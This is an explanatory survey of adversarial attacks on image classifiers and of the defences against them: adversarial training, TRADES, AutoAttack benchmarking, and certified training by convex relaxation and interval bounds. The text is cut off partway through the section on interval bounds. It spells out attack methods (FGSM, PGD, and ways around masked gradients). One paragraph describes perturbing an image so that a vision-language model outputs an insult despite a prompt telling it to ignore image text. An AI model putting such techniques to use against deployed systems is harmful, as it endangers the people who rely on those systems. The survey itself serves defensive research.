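# Adversarial training and robust optimisation as defences for neural networks, and why they treat all attacks alike

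## Adversarial examples, targeted attacks and the cost of an error

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a neural network give a wrong answer. The two main families of defence in the research are adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples generated as it learns, and certified robust optimisation, which trains it so that a mathematical proof can rule out an error for every change below a stated size. Both are usually uniform defences, meaning that their objective counts every wrong answer equally, even though some errors do more damage than others. A car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign may drive into crossing traffic, while one that mistakes a yield sign for a stop sign only stops unnecessarily.

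### From an input to an answer

Most of the research concerns classifiers, networks that sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. A classifier receives a picture as a row of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel (three if the picture is in colour), usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. Successive layers of arithmetic turn these numbers into one score per class. The scores, which the field calls logits, can be of any size and either sign. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities. With K classes and scores z₁ to z_K, the probability of class i is

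pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)),

so that every probability lies between 0 and 1 and all of them add up to 1. The classifier's answer, or label, is the class with the highest probability.

Suppose a road-sign classifier with three classes gives a photograph of a stop sign the scores 3 for stop, 1 for yield and 0 for speed limit. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the classifier answers "stop". If an attacker alters the photograph so that the stop score falls to 1 and the speed-limit score rises to 1.5, the answer becomes "speed limit", with a probability of about 0.45. The altered photograph often looks no different to a person.

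Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For each picture, they chose a wrong label and searched for the smallest change that would make the network assign it. They altered photographs of various things so that AlexNet, an image classifier, labelled them all as ostriches. The average change, over 64 pictures, was about 0.0065 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. They also showed that a network can withstand random noise and still fail when an attacker chooses the changes. A small network classified all its training images of handwritten digits correctly, and random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors, but adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy on those images to zero.

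Researchers still disagree about why such small changes to an input can fool a network. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attribute it mainly to networks responding linearly to their inputs. If a score is roughly a weighted sum over hundreds of pixels, tiny changes to each pixel, chosen to match the sign of its weight, add up to a large change in the score. They also point out that networks give these wrong answers with high confidence, so a high probability is not evidence that the input hasn't been manipulated.

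### The perturbation budget

An attacker who could change a picture without limit could replace it with a different one, and the classifier would not be at fault for the new label. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make, as measured by a stated distance. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes three distances in common use. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel, with no limit on how many pixels change. The L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. The L0 distance is the number of pixels changed, regardless of how much each one changes.

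The choice of distance affects which changes count as small. In a greyscale image of 784 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), changing every pixel by 0.1 gives an L∞ distance of 0.1 and an L2 distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Turning seven pixels from black to white gives a slightly smaller L2 distance, about 2.65, but an L∞ distance of 1, the maximum possible. A defence built for the first kind of change may do nothing against the second, so a claim of robustness means little unless its author states both the distance and ε.

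Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these distances perfectly measures how similar two pictures look to a person, but they rely on earlier work suggesting that the distances are reasonable approximations. Vorobeychik (2023) is more critical in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, arguing that computer security and computer vision prefer different distances because of research habits, with little analysis of actual threats. Researchers still use these distances because they are easy to compute and because a small enough ε guarantees that a person will not notice the change.

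A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. Robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound, since a better attack may lower it.

### Untargeted and targeted attacks

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack succeeds only if the network gives one particular wrong answer, which the attacker has picked beforehand. Vorobeychik writes both as versions of one problem. Let x be the input, y its true class, t the attacker's chosen class, δ the change, and ℓ a loss, a number that grows as the network's output f moves away from a given class. Then:

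- targeted attack: choose δ within the budget to minimise ℓ(f(x + δ), t);
- untargeted attack: choose δ within the budget to maximise ℓ(f(x + δ), y).

The attacker's chosen class appears only in the first line. In the second, one wrong answer is as good as another.

A source-target pair consists of an input's true class and the wrong class the attacker wants, for example stop sign to speed limit. Each of K classes has K − 1 possible targets, so there are K(K − 1) pairs, or 90 for ten classes and 1,806 for 43. Order matters because stop sign to speed limit and speed limit to stop sign are separate attacks, and one may be much easier than the other.

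Experimenters seldom report each of these pairs separately. Carlini and Wagner, who considered only targeted attacks, summarised their results for a random target, the easiest target to reach and the hardest. These summaries are sensible for comparing attacks but less useful for learning about a particular pair, because choosing targets at random averages over the pairs, and the easiest target for a stop sign may well be a harmless one.

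### Stating the threat

A threat model is the stated set of assumptions about what the attacker knows, wants and may change. The standard vocabulary for it comes from a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts the attacker's goals for predictive systems into disrupting a service, forcing wrong predictions and extracting private information. Adversarial examples are used to force wrong predictions. The taxonomy classes them as evasion, in which the attacker alters inputs to a network that is already trained and in use, and separates them from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training.

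A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between. White-box access is a strong assumption, but Vassilev and colleagues defend it as a way to test a system against the worst case. They also report black-box attacks that succeed with fewer than a thousand queries, so keeping a system secret does little to protect it. An attacker can also build examples against their own network and try them on the victim's. When Szegedy and colleagues did this with two similar digit networks, about a fifth of the examples made for one caused errors in the other.

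Vassilev and colleagues treat risk as a combination of how far an event threatens a system and how severe the outcome would be. However, their taxonomy classifies attacks by type of system, stage, goal, capability and knowledge, not by severity. They also decline to recommend how much risk is tolerable, which is reasonable because that depends on how the system is used. A threat model of this kind can describe an attack that makes a network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, but judging how much worse that attack is than another requires more information.

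### The cost matrix

That piece of information is a cost matrix, a table giving the harm of each source-target pair, with zero for correct answers. The rows are true classes and the columns are the network's answers. Here is one for the three-class sign reader, with figures invented for illustration:

| True sign | Answer: stop | Answer: yield | Answer: speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 4 | 10 |
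| Yield | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Speed limit | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Two hypothetical classifiers are each tested on 300 signs, 100 of each kind. An attacker can make the first classify 30 stop signs as speed limits and the second classify 30 yield signs as stop signs, but can cause no other errors. Both have a robust accuracy of 90%, but the total harm of these errors is 300 for the first and 30 for the second. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) defines a measure that distinguishes them, called robust cost, which is the total harm of the errors an attacker could still cause divided by the number of test inputs for which some error would be harmful. The robust cost is 1.0 for the first classifier and 0.1 for the second.

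Road signs are the stock example because, as Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner (2023) note in *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a car can read a sign only through its camera, so no other sensor can make up for a mistake. In a 2017 experiment they describe, black and white stickers on a stop sign led a classifier to label it a speed limit of 45. That classifier was a small research network, and systems that must first find the sign in a wider scene were harder to attack. One group at first reported that such systems withstood the known attacks, and later defeated them only with large, visible changes to the sign. The danger on real roads is therefore less certain than the example suggests, but missing a stop sign is still a worse error than stopping unnecessarily.

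In medicine, the more harmful error is usually to classify a malignant tumour as benign. If a classifier labels a melanoma harmless, the patient may lose the time in which treatment would have worked. The reverse error causes fright and perhaps an unnecessary biopsy, which is usually a smaller and more reversible harm.

Malware detection has only two classes, so only two kinds of error are possible. Carlini and Wagner remark that a malicious program that passes as harmless defeats the purpose of the detector. A harmless program that raises an alarm causes its user some annoyance, and the vendor loses customers if this happens often. Vorobeychik adds that only the writers of malicious programs have a reason to evade the detector. Motive of this kind belongs in the threat model and should be kept separate from harm, which belongs in the cost matrix. Attackers often want to cause the more harmful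 error, but not always. Pavlitska and colleagues describe attacks that alter shop logos and advertisements so that a classifier takes them for traffic signs, which is supposedly the less harmful error.

Someone has to set the costs in the table, and they depend on whose harm counts, which the mathematics does not determine. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness* defines cost as potential harm to whoever deploys the model, but an error does not harm a hospital in the same way as its patients, or a carmaker in the same way as a pedestrian.

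### The complaint against uniform defences

The objection that existing defences treat all targeted attacks alike dates from 2018. Luo, Li and colleagues (2018), in *On Configurable Defense against Adversarial Example Attacks*, wrote that defences try to raise a system's overall robustness but "do not differentiate different targeted attacks", although the impacts of those attacks may vary greatly. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness*, also from 2018, made the same objection to a leading method of certified training, which penalised every change of class equally.

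Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, so a network that resisted all untargeted attacks within the budget would also resist all targeted ones, including the dangerous ones. Nobody would then need a cost matrix, which explains why uniform robustness was a natural aim. In practice, defences fall well short of that aim, so this argument doesn't rule out the need for a cost matrix. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of published defences that stronger attacks soon broke, and they list reduced accuracy on clean inputs as one drawback of adversarial training.

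Luo and colleagues go further and doubt that the aim is attainable. A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one per class, and an attack moves an input across the nearest boundary. Moving the boundary between stop and yield away from the stop signs makes them harder to attack, but it also brings the boundary closer to the yield signs, which become easier to attack. Luo and colleagues support this with a drawing but no proof, and a network with better internal features could in principle keep both classes further from the boundary. But when one class can gain distance only at the other's expense, an objective that counts all errors alike settles the trade-off without accounting for the harm each error would do. Luo and colleagues instead put a matrix of attack costs into the training loss.

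### The datasets

Five collections of images recur in the experiments. The number of source-target pairs follows from the number of classes.

| Dataset | Contents | Classes | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, in grey, 784 pixels each | 10 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 60,000 colour pictures of animals and vehicles, 32 by 32 pixels | 10 | 90 |
| ImageNet | A large collection of photographs of objects and animals | 1,000 | 999,000 |
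| GTSRB | Over 50,000 images of German traffic signs, published in 2011 | 43 | 1,806 |
| HAM10k (also HAM10000) | About 10,000 magnified photographs of skin lesions, melanoma among them | 7 | 42 |

Only the last two involve errors with practical consequences. No one is hurt when a classifier mistakes a frog for a ship, so a researcher who wants to study serious errors on CIFAR-10 has to invent a severity for each one. MNIST and CIFAR-10 are still the datasets usually used for testing, because their images are small and experiments on them take little computation.

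## How adversarial training works

Ordinary training shows a network labelled pictures and adjusts its weights, the numbers its layers multiply and add, to lower a loss. Adversarial training first alters each picture to raise the loss as far as the perturbation budget allows, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered picture.

### The min-max objective

The usual loss is cross-entropy, L = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives to the true class y. For the stop sign in the earlier example, the loss is 0.17 before the attack, when "stop" has a probability of 0.84, and 1.29 after it, when that probability has fallen to 0.27. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the objective of adversarial training in its standard form:

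min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, E for the average over pictures x and their labels y, and S for the set of changes δ that the budget allows. The inner maximisation, in square brackets, finds the most harmful change to each picture. The outer minimisation finds the weights that make the average of these worst cases as small as possible. Madry and colleagues gave the defence this form in 2017, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Talluri (2026) recounts in *AUTO-ART* that the 2017 work also set the standard test on CIFAR-10, an L∞ budget of 8/255. Each colour value has 256 possible levels, so this budget lets the attacker move every value up or down by as many as eight levels.

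No one can solve the objective exactly for a network of realistic size. In practice, training repeats four operations many thousands of times:

1. Draw a batch of labelled pictures, for example 1,024 of them.
2. Give each picture a small random change, then alter it in several steps that each try to raise the loss.
3. After every step, project the change back into the budget by trimming any pixel that has moved too far.
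4. Compute the loss on the altered pictures, adjust the weights slightly to lower it, and discard the altered pictures.

Training has to generate new attacks once the weights have changed, because the old alterations are no longer the most harmful and the network could memorise them if it kept seeing them.

### The fast gradient sign method

The simplest way to carry out the second operation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A linear classifier with four pixels and two classes is enough to derive it. The classifier computes a score s = w·x + b and answers "stop" if s is positive and "speed limit" if it is negative. With two classes, softmax gives "stop" a probability of p = 1/(1 + exp(−s)). Suppose that

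w = (2, −1, 3, −2), b = −1.3 and x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.3).

The score is then 1.2 − 0.4 + 1.5 − 0.6 − 1.3 = 0.4, so the classifier outputs "stop" with a probability of 0.60.

The attacker needs the gradient of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. For this classifier, the gradient for pixel i is −(1 − p)wᵢ, which gives (−0.80, 0.40, −1.20, 0.80). An L∞ budget limits each pixel separately, so the attacker has no reason to hold back on any of them. The best plan is to move every pixel by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

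δ = ε × sign(∇ₓL).

With ε = 0.1, the change is (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1). The score falls by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 0.8, to −0.4, and the answer becomes "speed limit". The loss rises from 0.51 to 0.91. No change within the budget could lower the score further, because the score is a weighted sum and every term has already fallen as far as it can.

Random noise of the same size shifts the score much less, because its effects on different pixels partly cancel. In this example, random signs typically shift the score by about 0.42, and are as likely to raise it as to lower it. The difference grows with the number of pixels. If a classifier had 784 pixels and every weight were 1 or −1, FGSM would shift the score by 78.4 and random signs by about 2.8. Consistent with this, Szegedy and colleagues found that random noise reduced a digit network's accuracy far less than smaller adversarial changes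 did.

### Projected gradient descent

FGSM finds the worst change exactly only when the model is linear. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the picture changes, so the direction that looks most harmful at the start may stop being harmful halfway. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack that Madry and colleagues used for training, takes smaller steps of size α and computes a new gradient after each one:

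δₜ₊₁ = proj_S( δₜ + α × sign(∇L(f_θ(x + δₜ), y)) ).

For an L∞ budget, the projection, proj_S, limits how far each pixel can move from its original value. With a budget of eight levels, if a pixel has already moved up by seven and the next step would add two, the projection reduces the total change from nine to eight. A single step of size ε from the unaltered picture is the same as FGSM.

Bartoldson and colleagues follow common practice and use ten steps of 2/255 from a random starting point. A pixel can cross its whole allowed range in eight such steps, so the search can reverse a bad start. PGD is still not guaranteed to find the worst change. An adversarially trained network has learned to resist the changes that PGD found, and a better search may find others that fool it. Each extra step also requires another forward and backward pass through the network. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate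 that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

### What the main variants change

TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, changes the loss. A network can fail under attack in two ways. It may get the picture wrong even without an attack, or it may get it right but with the picture so close to a boundary that a small change moves it across. TRADES gives each kind of failure its own term:

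L(f(x), y) + β × max over δ in S of KL(f(x), f(x + δ)).

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture. The second measures instability using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far one set of probabilities is from another. For the attacked stop sign, the divergence is about 0.75. With β = 5, the setting that Bartoldson and colleagues use, instability adds about 3.7 to the loss and the ordinary term adds 0.17. The inner maximisation differs from Madry's because it searches for the change that moves the network's output furthest from its output on the unaltered picture, whether or not that output was correct.

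A higher β makes the network more stable but usually less accurate on clean pictures. Scores from late 2020 in RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, a public leaderboard of defences, illustrate this trade-off. For two networks of the same design, Madry's method had 44.04% robust accuracy and 87.14% clean accuracy, while TRADES had 53.08% and 84.92%. The budget was slightly smaller for the TRADES network (7.9/255), but not by enough to explain its higher robust accuracy.

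In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter reduced the computation needed for the attack by replacing PGD with one FGSM step from a random starting point. Their smaller network reached 43.21% on the same leaderboard, almost as high as Madry's. However, single-step training can suddenly fail through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network's accuracy under FGSM rises sharply partway through training while its accuracy under PGD falls to almost nothing. This happens because the loss surface becomes so curved that the gradient at the starting point no longer leads FGSM to harmful changes, although PGD can still find them.

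*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares single-step and ten-step training on CIFAR-100, the 100-class companion to CIFAR-10. At the standard budget, a single-step method that adds noise before its step reached a robust accuracy of 22.68%, against 23.78% for ten-step PGD training. At four times that budget, 32/255, the single-step method fell to 0.00%, while PGD training reached 4.13% and a single-step method with a safeguard against collapse reached 3.46%. Even the best of these networks is nearly useless at the larger budget, so the more practical finding is that using one step instead of ten lowers robust accuracy by only about a percentage point at the standard budget, provided that training remains stable.

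Adversarial weight perturbation, a method from 2020, attacks the weights as well as the pictures. Before each update, it shifts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss on the attacked batch, computes the update at the shifted weights, and then removes the shift. The aim is to find weights whose neighbours also have a low loss, since such weights tend to work better on new pictures. With the same network design as Madry's and no extra data, it reached 56.17%. Other variants, including MART, count some training pictures more heavily than others.

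The largest gains have come from more data. An adversarially trained network tends to do far better on its training pictures than on new ones. When Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) attacked a leading CIFAR-10 network in *MeanSparse*, its robust accuracy was 93.44% on training pictures and 73.87% on test pictures. On the 2020 leaderboard, one very large network design scored 57.14% with only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures and 65.87% with extra pictures. Researchers later used image generators, which can produce new training pictures in almost any quantity. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 500 million samples, with one real CIFAR-10 picture for every seven generated ones. Another of their networks, trained only on generated pictures, still reached 71.7%.

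### Masked gradients

Many early defences looked strong because they made the gradient zero or misleading. FGSM and PGD follow the gradient, so they missed small changes to the input that could still fool the network. Researchers call this masked or obfuscated gradients.

This can easily happen with the four-pixel classifier. Suppose its designer adds a step that rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before computing the score. A tiny change to a pixel now usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero, FGSM leaves the picture unchanged, and the classifier appears perfectly robust. But an attacker who ignores the rounding and computes the gradient of the original classifier gets the same change as before, (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1). The altered pixels are already whole tenths, so rounding doesn't affect them, and the answer becomes "speed limit".

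Masking can also arise without any such step. If the designer multiplies all the weights and b by 100, every answer stays the same, but the score for the stop sign rises from 0.4 to 40. The probability of "stop" is now so close to 1 that a computer working at ordinary precision rounds it to exactly 1. The factor (1 − p) then makes the gradient zero, so the attack cannot use it to work out how to change the input.

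Talluri says that Athalye and colleagues broke seven defences from a single 2018 conference using attacks designed around such problems. The 2020 leaderboard lists four published defences with clean accuracies of about 89% to 94% and robust accuracies of 1.35%, 0.28%, 0.26% and 0.00%. An undefended network also had a robust accuracy of 0.00%.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein released in 2020, is a fixed set of four attacks that the user doesn't need to tune. This matters because researchers have little incentive to tune attacks well when testing their own defences. According to Talluri, when Croce and Hein applied it to more than 50 defended models, they measured lower robust accuracy than before in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

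The attacks differ in ways that make it unlikely that one flaw will stop them all:

- The first is a version of PGD that sets its own step size and tries to raise the cross-entropy loss.
- The second uses the same search with a different loss, which divides the true class's lead by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged, so the trick described above no longer hides the gradient.
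- The third, called FAB, looks for the smallest change that carries the picture across a boundary.
- The fourth, called Square Attack, alters random square patches and keeps the alterations that help. It uses only the network's outputs, so masked gradients do not affect it.

In the standard version of the software, the second and third attacks are targeted and repeat the search for up to nine wrong classes. That covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but only the nine most likely of 999 on ImageNet. Targeting specific classes makes the search more thorough, because an untargeted attack may move towards the boundary that looks nearest and fail to cross it when it could have crossed another. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, uses the targeted form of PGD as a separate test alongside the full set of attacks.

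The score does not record this information about targets. A picture counts as a failure if any of the four attacks produces a wrong answer, whatever that answer is, and as robust otherwise. RobustBench therefore labels its rankings "untargeted".

RobustBench ranks defences by their accuracy under AutoAttack and also lists their clean accuracy, network design and use of extra data. It has separate rankings for different datasets and budgets. Its organisers restrict the kinds of model they admit, to exclude defences that merely obstruct gradient-based attacks, and they accept results from custom attacks that lower a model's score.

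AutoAttack remains the usual test, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as widely considered the most reliable one. It can still miss successful attacks. Talluri cites a later method that found more of them on 16 of 20 defended models, and work showing that TRADES can mask gradients under some training settings. The error is probably modest for conventionally trained networks. Bartoldson and colleagues note that a simple 40-step PGD attack gives accuracies only about one point higher than AutoAttack, so AutoAttack's four attacks together add little to a single well-run one.

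### From 44% to 75%

The table shows progress on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The figures up to 2020 are from RobustBench, and the last two are from Bartoldson et al. and Amini et al.

| Defence | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| PGD training | 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES | 2019 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Weight perturbation with extra data | 2020 | 88.25% | 60.04% |
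| Very large network with extra data | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Scaled-up training on generated pictures | 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 2024 | 93.63% | 75.28% |

MeanSparse, the method behind the highest score, involves no further training. Amini and colleagues take a trained network and measure the average and spread of each group of internal features over the training images. They then replace values close to the average with the average, reasoning that small deviations carry little information about the class but that attackers can exploit them. On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4/255, half as large, the method raised the best robust accuracy from 59.56% to 62.12% with almost no loss of clean accuracy.

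This filter resembles the rounding step in the four-pixel example, since a small change to a filtered value has no effect and so no gradient. Amini and colleagues acknowledge that the filter masks gradients, but report that it also helps against black-box attacks, which do not use gradients, and that an attack designed with full knowledge of the filter removes only a small part of the gain. Even so, the 1.6 points the filter adds on CIFAR-10 are less reliable than the 73.71% achieved without it.

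These were still the highest scores on the leaderboard in July 2026, when Bunzel (2026) analysed it in *VanillaBench*. The newest model listed dated from 2024, which may partly reflect declining interest in the ranking. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, claims 76.4% on CIFAR-10 for a method that replaces the network's last layer with a comparison of distances to typical examples of each class. The new layer also obstructs gradients, so Wang attacked it through substitute models. Under that procedure, the 73.71% network scored 74.1%, so the 76.4% is not directly comparable with the leaderboard. Replacing the layer also reduced clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%.

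### How far more computation could go

Bartoldson and colleagues also asked whether larger networks and more data would eventually solve the problem. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million generated pictures of varying quality, and fitted formulas that predict the loss from these quantities. Based on the formulas, the previous record-holder, with 267 million weights, seemed too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with 79 million weights then beat it by about one point using the same amount of training compute.

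Longer-range predictions have robust accuracy growing slowly and levelling off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024. These predictions extrapolate far beyond the experiments and assume that methods stay the same, so they are better evidence against scaling alone than against progress in general.

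To find out why the curve levels off, the researchers examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures on which attacks defeated their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, tried to label the attacked versions. They could not reliably recognise the original class in 727 of them, which the researchers classed as invalid. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the human labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network. Attacks on a robust network sometimes make a horse look like another animal, and it is then unclear that the network has made an error. If people could label all the remaining pictures, their average accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The study was small and its human participants were not independent, but it gives a reason to doubt that 100% is the right target for this test.

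In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), also from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describe robustness on CIFAR-10 as still unsolved and test a different approach, using extra computation at the time of answering. Their experiments used models that answer questions about images. In one, they used PGD to alter an image so that the model would produce an insulting sentence, and some prompts told the model to ignore any text in the image. For a model with extensive adversarial training, this instruction raised the attacker's loss after 300 steps from 12.4 to 21.1, leaving the attack much further from succeeding. For a model with no adversarial training, the attack succeeded despite the instruction. Extra computation of this kind seems to add to the benefits of adversarial training but cannot yet replace it.

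### The price in clean accuracy

Adversarial training usually makes a network worse at classifying ordinary pictures. One explanation is that some patterns help to predict the class but are so faint that a change within the budget can reverse them. A robust network has to ignore these patterns, so it loses information that an ordinary network uses. Bunzel cites theoretical work that treats the loss of accuracy as inherent, and other work arguing that better methods can reduce or remove it.

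Papers on defences seldom report how much clean accuracy is lost, because they compare new robust networks with older robust ones. *VanillaBench* compares all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with "vanilla" networks, which are trained without attacks. Bunzel subtracts the clean accuracy of a vanilla network from that of each robust one, using several reference points. The best vanilla network shows how much accuracy a user gives up by choosing a robust one, while a vanilla network of the same design comes closer to isolating the effect of adversarial training. For 94 of the models, no one had published a figure for the same design, so Bunzel used one for a similar design. The last column excludes these models.

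| Dataset and budget | Models | Average gap to the best undefended network | Average gap to the same or a similar design | Same design only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 points | −7.6 points | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 points | −3.5 points | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 points | −17.5 points | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 points | −8.5 points | −8.5 points |

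The averages include old and weak models, but the most robust ones are also less accurate on ordinary pictures. The ten most robust networks score an average of 5.9 percentage points below the best undefended network on CIFAR-10 and 13.1 points below it on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the best undefended network is 99.5% accurate and the most robust network about 93.6%, so the robust network makes roughly thirteen times as many errors.

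That comparison overstates how much adversarial training itself reduces accuracy, since the best undefended networks have newer designs and some learned from huge collections of additional pictures. Bunzel also took the reference accuracies from published sources without measuring them again, and the CIFAR lists contain only 20 to 22 entries. Comparing networks of the same design therefore gives a better estimate of the loss, about eight points for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The loss has shrunk over time, with the average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rising from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024. Even the smaller loss may be too large for a user whose system rarely faces an attacker, because the extra errors occur every day and the protection matters only under attack.

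### The inputs that remain vulnerable

A robust accuracy of 75.28% means that the best-ranked CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 24.72% of test pictures when an attacker can choose how to alter them. It gets some of these pictures wrong even without an attack. For the highest-scoring networks, the table separates those errors from the ones that occur only under attack, using the accuracies that Amini and colleagues report.

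| Dataset and budget | Wrong without an attack | Wrong only under attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 6.37% | 18.35% | 24.72% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 24.83% | 30.39% | 55.22% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 21.14% | 16.74% | 37.88% |

Pictures that people could not label either explain only some of the errors on CIFAR-10. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed these 727 invalid pictures from the test, their own network still failed under attack on 20.51% of the rest, even though CIFAR-10 is the easiest of these three datasets. A stronger attack than AutoAttack could only increase that share.

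## How certified training proves that a label cannot change

A failed attack does not prove that the network is safe at that picture, because the search may have missed a change that would alter the label. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. A small digit network still labelled a picture an eight after an attack using 200 steps of PGD and ten random restarts, at an L∞ budget of 0.1. An exhaustive search then found a change within the same budget that turned the label into a two.

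A certified defence tries to produce a certificate, a proof that no change to the input within the budget alters the label. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. The share that the network would still classify correctly under the best possible attack lies between certified accuracy and the robust accuracy that researchers measure by running attacks.

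### Bounding the worst case

Robust optimisation is the branch of mathematics that looks for the best decision when some data are uncertain but lie within known limits. Here the uncertain data are the pixels, and the limits are the perturbation budget. Adversarial training has the same aim, but PGD may stop short of the highest loss the attacker could cause. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) explains that adversarial training therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and the true worst case may stay high. Certified training minimises an upper bound, so if that bound is low, the true worst case must be low too.

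Computing the worst case exactly is usually too slow. Most of these networks use ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each neuron whose input could have either sign doubles the number of cases to check, so 30 such neurons produce about a billion cases. The general problem is NP-complete, and the running time of exact methods can grow exponentially with network size.

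### Convex relaxation

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, replace the hard problem with an easier one that never underestimates the attacker. A network with two pixels, two hidden neurons and two classes is enough to show how. The neurons receive the inputs

a₁ = x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = x₁ − x₂ − 0.1,

and the score for "stop" is ReLU(a₁), while the score for "speed limit" is 2 × ReLU(a₂). For a stop sign with pixels 0.6 and 0.4, the scores are 1.0 and 0.2, so "stop" leads by 0.8. Suppose the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.15.

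1. Bound each neuron. Over all the allowed changes, a₁ stays between 0.7 and 1.3, and a₂ stays between −0.2 and 0.4.
2. Replace the bends with straight lines. The first neuron's input is always positive, so its ReLU has no effect. The second neuron's input can have either sign, and the graph of its ReLU bends at zero. Wong and Kolter let the output take any value in the triangle between this bent graph and the straight line joining its ends. The triangle contains outputs that no real picture could produce, which only helps the attacker.
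3. Solve the easier problem. With only straight lines left, finding the smallest possible lead of the true class over a rival is a linear program, a standard type of problem that computers can solve exactly. The smallest lead here is 0.2, with pixels of 0.75 and 0.25. It is positive, so no allowed change can turn "stop" into "speed limit". With more classes, the method repeats this step for every wrong one.
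4. Train on the bound. The smallest leads replace the ordinary scores in the loss, and training adjusts the weights to lower it.

Solving a linear program for every picture and every wrong class would make training far too slow. But each linear program has a companion problem, called its dual, and any valid solution to the dual, even if it is not the best one, gives a safe bound. Wong and Kolter compute such a solution with one backward pass through a slightly modified network.

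On MNIST, with an L∞ budget of 0.1, their network misclassified 1.80% of unaltered digits and 4.11% under a PGD attack. The method could not certify 5.82% of the digits, so the best possible attack would cause an error rate between 4.11% and 5.82%. For an ordinary network, PGD raised the error rate from 1.07% to 81.68%, and the method could not certify any digits. Useful certificates therefore depend on training the network so that its labels can be certified. That training took about five hours on one graphics processor, between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training.

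The same calculation can also screen pictures when the network is in use. If the network's label for a picture is provably stable, an attacker cannot have changed a correct label to a wrong one by altering the picture within the budget. Flagging every other picture catches all such attacks, but also raises some false alarms.

### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps the first of these steps and applies it all the way through the network. For each neuron, it tracks the centre μ and the radius r of the range of possible values. A layer with weights W and offsets b changes them to

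μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

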